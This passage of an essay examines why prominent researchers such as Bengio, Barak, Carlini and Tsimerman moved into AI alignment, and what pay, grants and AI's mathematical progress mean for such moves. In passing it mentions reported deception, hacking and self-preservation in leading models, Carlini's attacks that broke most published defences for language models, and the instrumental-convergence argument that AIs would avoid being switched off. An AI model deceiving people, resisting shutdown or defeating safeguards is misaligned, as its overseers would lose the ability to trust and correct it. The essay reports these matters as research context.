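Bengio had the least to learn, since he had helped create the methods that worried him. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, convinced him that AI might match human abilities much sooner than he had thought, and in spring 2023 he began to warn publicly about the risks. That May, the BBC ran a headline saying he felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio denies saying this but confirms that he was facing a psychological challenge.

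Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory, in June 2025. In *Introducing LawZero*, he says he did so because of growing evidence of deception, hacking and self-preservation in leading AI models. The Decoder puts its initial funding at nearly $30 million, from donors including Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Bengio had decided to move into alignment two years earlier, while he was a tenured professor, and the donations paid for a staff. He expected the money to cover about 18 months of basic research, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025), which works out at about $20 million a year.

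Bengio has since divided his time between research and public warnings. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on behalf of governments, and co-wrote a 2024 proposal for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. He was still at LawZero in January 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that he had become more optimistic about a technical solution. He has since addressed the UN Security Council on uncontrolled AI.

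### Barak, Carlini and Tsimerman

Barak, a Harvard theorist known for his work in cryptography and complexity, took up the theory of deep learning in the late 2010s and joined OpenAI in January 2024 while on leave from Harvard. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, an essay from January 2025, he argued that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence, but that AI would not become safe by default. At OpenAI he co-wrote a paper on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall its written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. He taught a course on AI safety at Harvard in autumn 2025. In his essays he explains his opinions more fully than why he moved when he did.

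Aaronson and Barak are especially relevant to the case for unrestricted funding because both became Simons Investigators in 2017 and could arguably have used the award to work on the theory of alignment. Barak moved towards deep learning in the following years, so the freedom may have helped. But neither worked mainly on alignment until OpenAI paid him to, about five years after the award for Aaronson and more than six for Barak.

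Carlini hardly had to change subject. He trained in computer security at Berkeley and became known for breaking defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network. After seven years at Google he moved to Anthropic in March 2025, initially for a year, and gave restrictions on publishing security research at Google DeepMind as a reason for leaving. That October he and colleagues reported attacks on 12 published defences for language models. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although their inventors had usually reported almost no successful attacks. He was still publishing with Anthropic in spring 2026. He did much the same kind of work at both companies, so his move shows more about why a security researcher chooses one laboratory over another than about why one moves into alignment.

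Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, received a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. In the two years before, he had given up "fun side projects" for work he thought would impress the medal committee, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). His account supports Borjas and Doran's inference, based only on publication records, that competing for a major prize keeps mathematicians in their established lines of research.

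However, the medal does not explain his interest in safety. He co-wrote a paper in 2025 on ways that AI might kill most or all people, before learning in January 2026 that he had won, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. He hopes to prove that groups of AI agents will not act in unintended ways, and thinks a machine learning laboratory is the best place to work on safety. BetaKit reports that he is leaving the university, but *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) calls the move a leave of absence. It is too early to judge his work at the laboratory or whether he will stay.

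### Interest first, pay later

| Researcher | Early public sign of interest | First known pay for mainly safety work | University post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | Blog comment, 2022 | OpenAI, June 2022 | Kept |
| Bengio | Public warnings, spring 2023 | LawZero, June 2025 | Kept |
| Barak | Essay on AI takeover, 2022 | OpenAI, January 2024 | Kept |
| Carlini | Attacks on neural networks, by 2017 | Google, 2018 | None |
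| Tsimerman | Paper on AI catastrophes, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 | On leave |

None of the five appears to have become interested because of an alignment grant. The evidence is strongest for Aaronson, who had written about what would move him before OpenAI approached him. The others mostly explained their moves afterwards, when it is easy to overlook salary and remember worthier motives. Pay still mattered, since Aaronson and Barak made safety their main work only when a company employed them to do it, but Tsimerman had shifted his research towards AI safety before he joined OpenAI.

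These five are also famous, unusually open about their reasons, and on this list because they moved. There are few accounts from researchers who declined an offer, or who moved quietly after winning a grant. Even a random sample of five senior researchers who had moved would be too small to show that grants rarely start such moves. If 45% of all moves began with a grant, a sample of five would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). The five accounts show that a senior researcher can become interested without a grant, but not how many others would move if someone offered them one.

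### What AI researchers told interviewers

Larger studies have asked AI researchers about safety, though most of these studies describe an earlier period. Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release. About three-quarters thought AI would eventually reach general human ability, but many expected this to take more than 50 years. They were split on whether alignment would be a serious problem. Some expected developers to solve it as part of their normal work, and others thought testing would catch any failures. When Gates followed up months later, about half said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only about one in seven said it had led them to do anything new at work.

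In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, compared with about half in 2016. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field published in 2025, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. This is the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

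Mathematicians may now be at a similar stage. A mathematician opened the 2026 forum discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* by describing colleagues who used to respond to warnings about AI with incredulous stares. They now also ask what they should do, and the mathematician has no good answer for them. Through personal conversations, the mathematician had led about 20 people to put the chance of catastrophe above 5%, but Gates's follow-up suggests that far fewer will change their work.

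### What newcomers lack besides money

Theorists most often say they lack problems they can start on. Aaronson wrote in the comments on his 2024 post that problems of the form "formalize X" are "a dime a dozen", while good conjectures about something already formalised are much rarer. A participant in the forum discussion complained that many alignment problems are either ill-defined or intractable. Some require proofs about arbitrary computer programs, which are usually too varied to prove much about. Others involve asking what would follow if a true mathematical statement were false, and a mathematician can't begin until someone decides what that question means.

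Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, is trying to help newcomers with a public collection of problems in eight research agendas. AI models generated more than 100 pages of it, so a newcomer may still need an expert to say which problems matter. Another participant in the discussion doubted that anyone could usefully point newcomers to the important parts.

Newcomers also need to know somebody in the field. Leike helped Aaronson enter it, and Christiano's work gave him something to build on. *AI chased me from academia* is a first-person account of an academic's move to the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley non-profit that Christiano founded. The academic didn't know where to begin but had a friend there. Obligations to students discourage such moves. Aaronson said his biggest hesitation about taking leave was over the students who had been counting on his quantum computing course.

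Computing power matters much more to some researchers than to others. *菲尔兹奖得主Jacob Tsimerman宣布加盟OpenAI安全部门* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that one large frontier AI experiment costs tens of millions of dollars, while a traditional academic institution's annual computing budget is several hundred thousand to several million. It gives no source for either figure. A complexity theorist can usually do without such experiments, but a security researcher who wants to attack the newest models needs access to them and permission to attack. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to protect researchers who test models in good faith, because such testing could get them banned under the companies' terms of service.

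Joining a company solves the access problem but can make publishing harder. Aaronson agreed not to share OpenAI's proprietary information, and has said he never wants a job where he must censor what he says about the central problems he works on. Outside companies, much alignment research appears on forums and blogs, and most academic hiring committees give such work little weight. This matters most to young theorists, whom departments must judge for PhD admission, hiring, tenure and promotion, as Fortnow and Gasarch note in *Computational Complexity* (2026).

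### Five million dollars apiece

Huxiu also reports, again without citing a source, that senior scientists at leading AI companies receive total pay of $500,000 to $1.5 million a year, compared with salaries of $150,000 to $350,000 for tenured professors. Aaronson's whole grant is $550,000 a year, near the bottom of the range for one such scientist. If the trade-off that Myers and Tham found between professors' own pay and their research funding held for larger changes, professors would value a 20% pay rise about as much as a tenfold increase in research funding. A grant would then have to raise the researcher's own pay to compete with a company's offer.

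Some people in the alignment community have proposed doing that by offering leading mathematicians millions of dollars each, with Terence Tao as the usual example. They argue that one exceptional person might achieve more than many ordinary researchers, and that the cost would be small compared with what companies spend on AI. No one can be sure that a mathematician would refuse until someone asks. Aaronson's move began when readers asked whether he would work on alignment, although they had no job to offer him.

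Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, published the essay *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, less than two weeks before Aaronson announced his move. He argued that paying geniuses from other fields $5 million each would not produce great alignment work, because they would not know where the real difficulties lay, and neither they nor their funders could tell good work from bad. He had more hope for a credible promise to pay large sums afterwards to whoever produced good work. Late rewards also work better in Manso's model, but because early ones encourage people to play safe. Both approaches require someone who can recognise success.

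Aaronson objected instead that funders could pay for his time, but he did not expect to do good work on a question that didn't interest him. His objection is a reason to look for an interesting question first, but it does not rule out paying well once someone has found one.

Recent moves to AI companies suggest that a good offer can attract top mathematicians, at least when it includes computing power and able colleagues as well as pay. The mathematician who started the forum discussion says that people who have run leading research groups for decades are joining OpenAI without having spent five minutes considering the risk of catastrophe. This mathematician thought it would be much easier to persuade them not to go than to direct them to alignment. A large salary therefore won't help alignment unless the job is restricted to alignment work. For $5 million, a philanthropist could instead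 fund three groups like Aaronson's for three years. Writing to a theorist to propose a well-chosen problem would be a first step that costs almost nothing.

### Pushed out by the machines

AI's success in mathematics is now giving theorists a reason to leave their old problems. In May 2026, Tsimerman was one of the nine mathematicians who checked an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. According to Huxiu, he had once tried the same approach and given up because it would take too long. He told Quanta Magazine that he expects AI to be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years, and he has stopped taking graduate students because the careers they are training for may not exist.

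The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow was far less impressed that June. On the blog Computational Complexity (2026), he complained that he couldn't get an AI to produce a complete computer-checked proof of even a trivial fact about complexity classes. He predicted it would fail on questions vastly easier than P versus NP.

Part of that scepticism was soon out of date. In October OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, about a tenth of those it had tried, after roughly three hours of computing on each. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. The solutions did not include one for P versus NP. Aaronson had already written in September that he no longer expected ever to prove a theorem because someone needed him to, and had invited mathematical researchers to join the dozens of colleagues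 who had turned to alignment.

Many theorists are responding in other ways. Aaronson's *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (2026) describes how his wife, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks of a sabbatical working out how the AI's proof works so that she could explain it to others. Ken Ono, a leading number theorist, had already left the University of Virginia for Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics. In a guest post on Aaronson's blog, Pravesh Kothari, Raghu Meka and Prasad Raghavendra say they want theorists to focus on new definitions, questions and explanations. They propose a conference track for short papers, where a computer-checked certificate replaces the written proof and reviewers ignore how hard the proof was.

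According to Manso, researchers have more reason to move when they value success in the new field more than success in the old one. AI could give them more reason to move by making success in the old field worth less, but it may also reduce the value of proving theorems about alignment. The answerable technical question that Aaronson asked for in 2022 is the kind of problem a model might now solve in an afternoon. Researchers would still need to decide what to formalise, and alignment has plenty of that work, but it may not suit those who prefer proving theorems. Tsimerman wrote in May that many mathematicians mainly enjoy solving problems, and that many may no longer want to do mathematics if AI takes this away.
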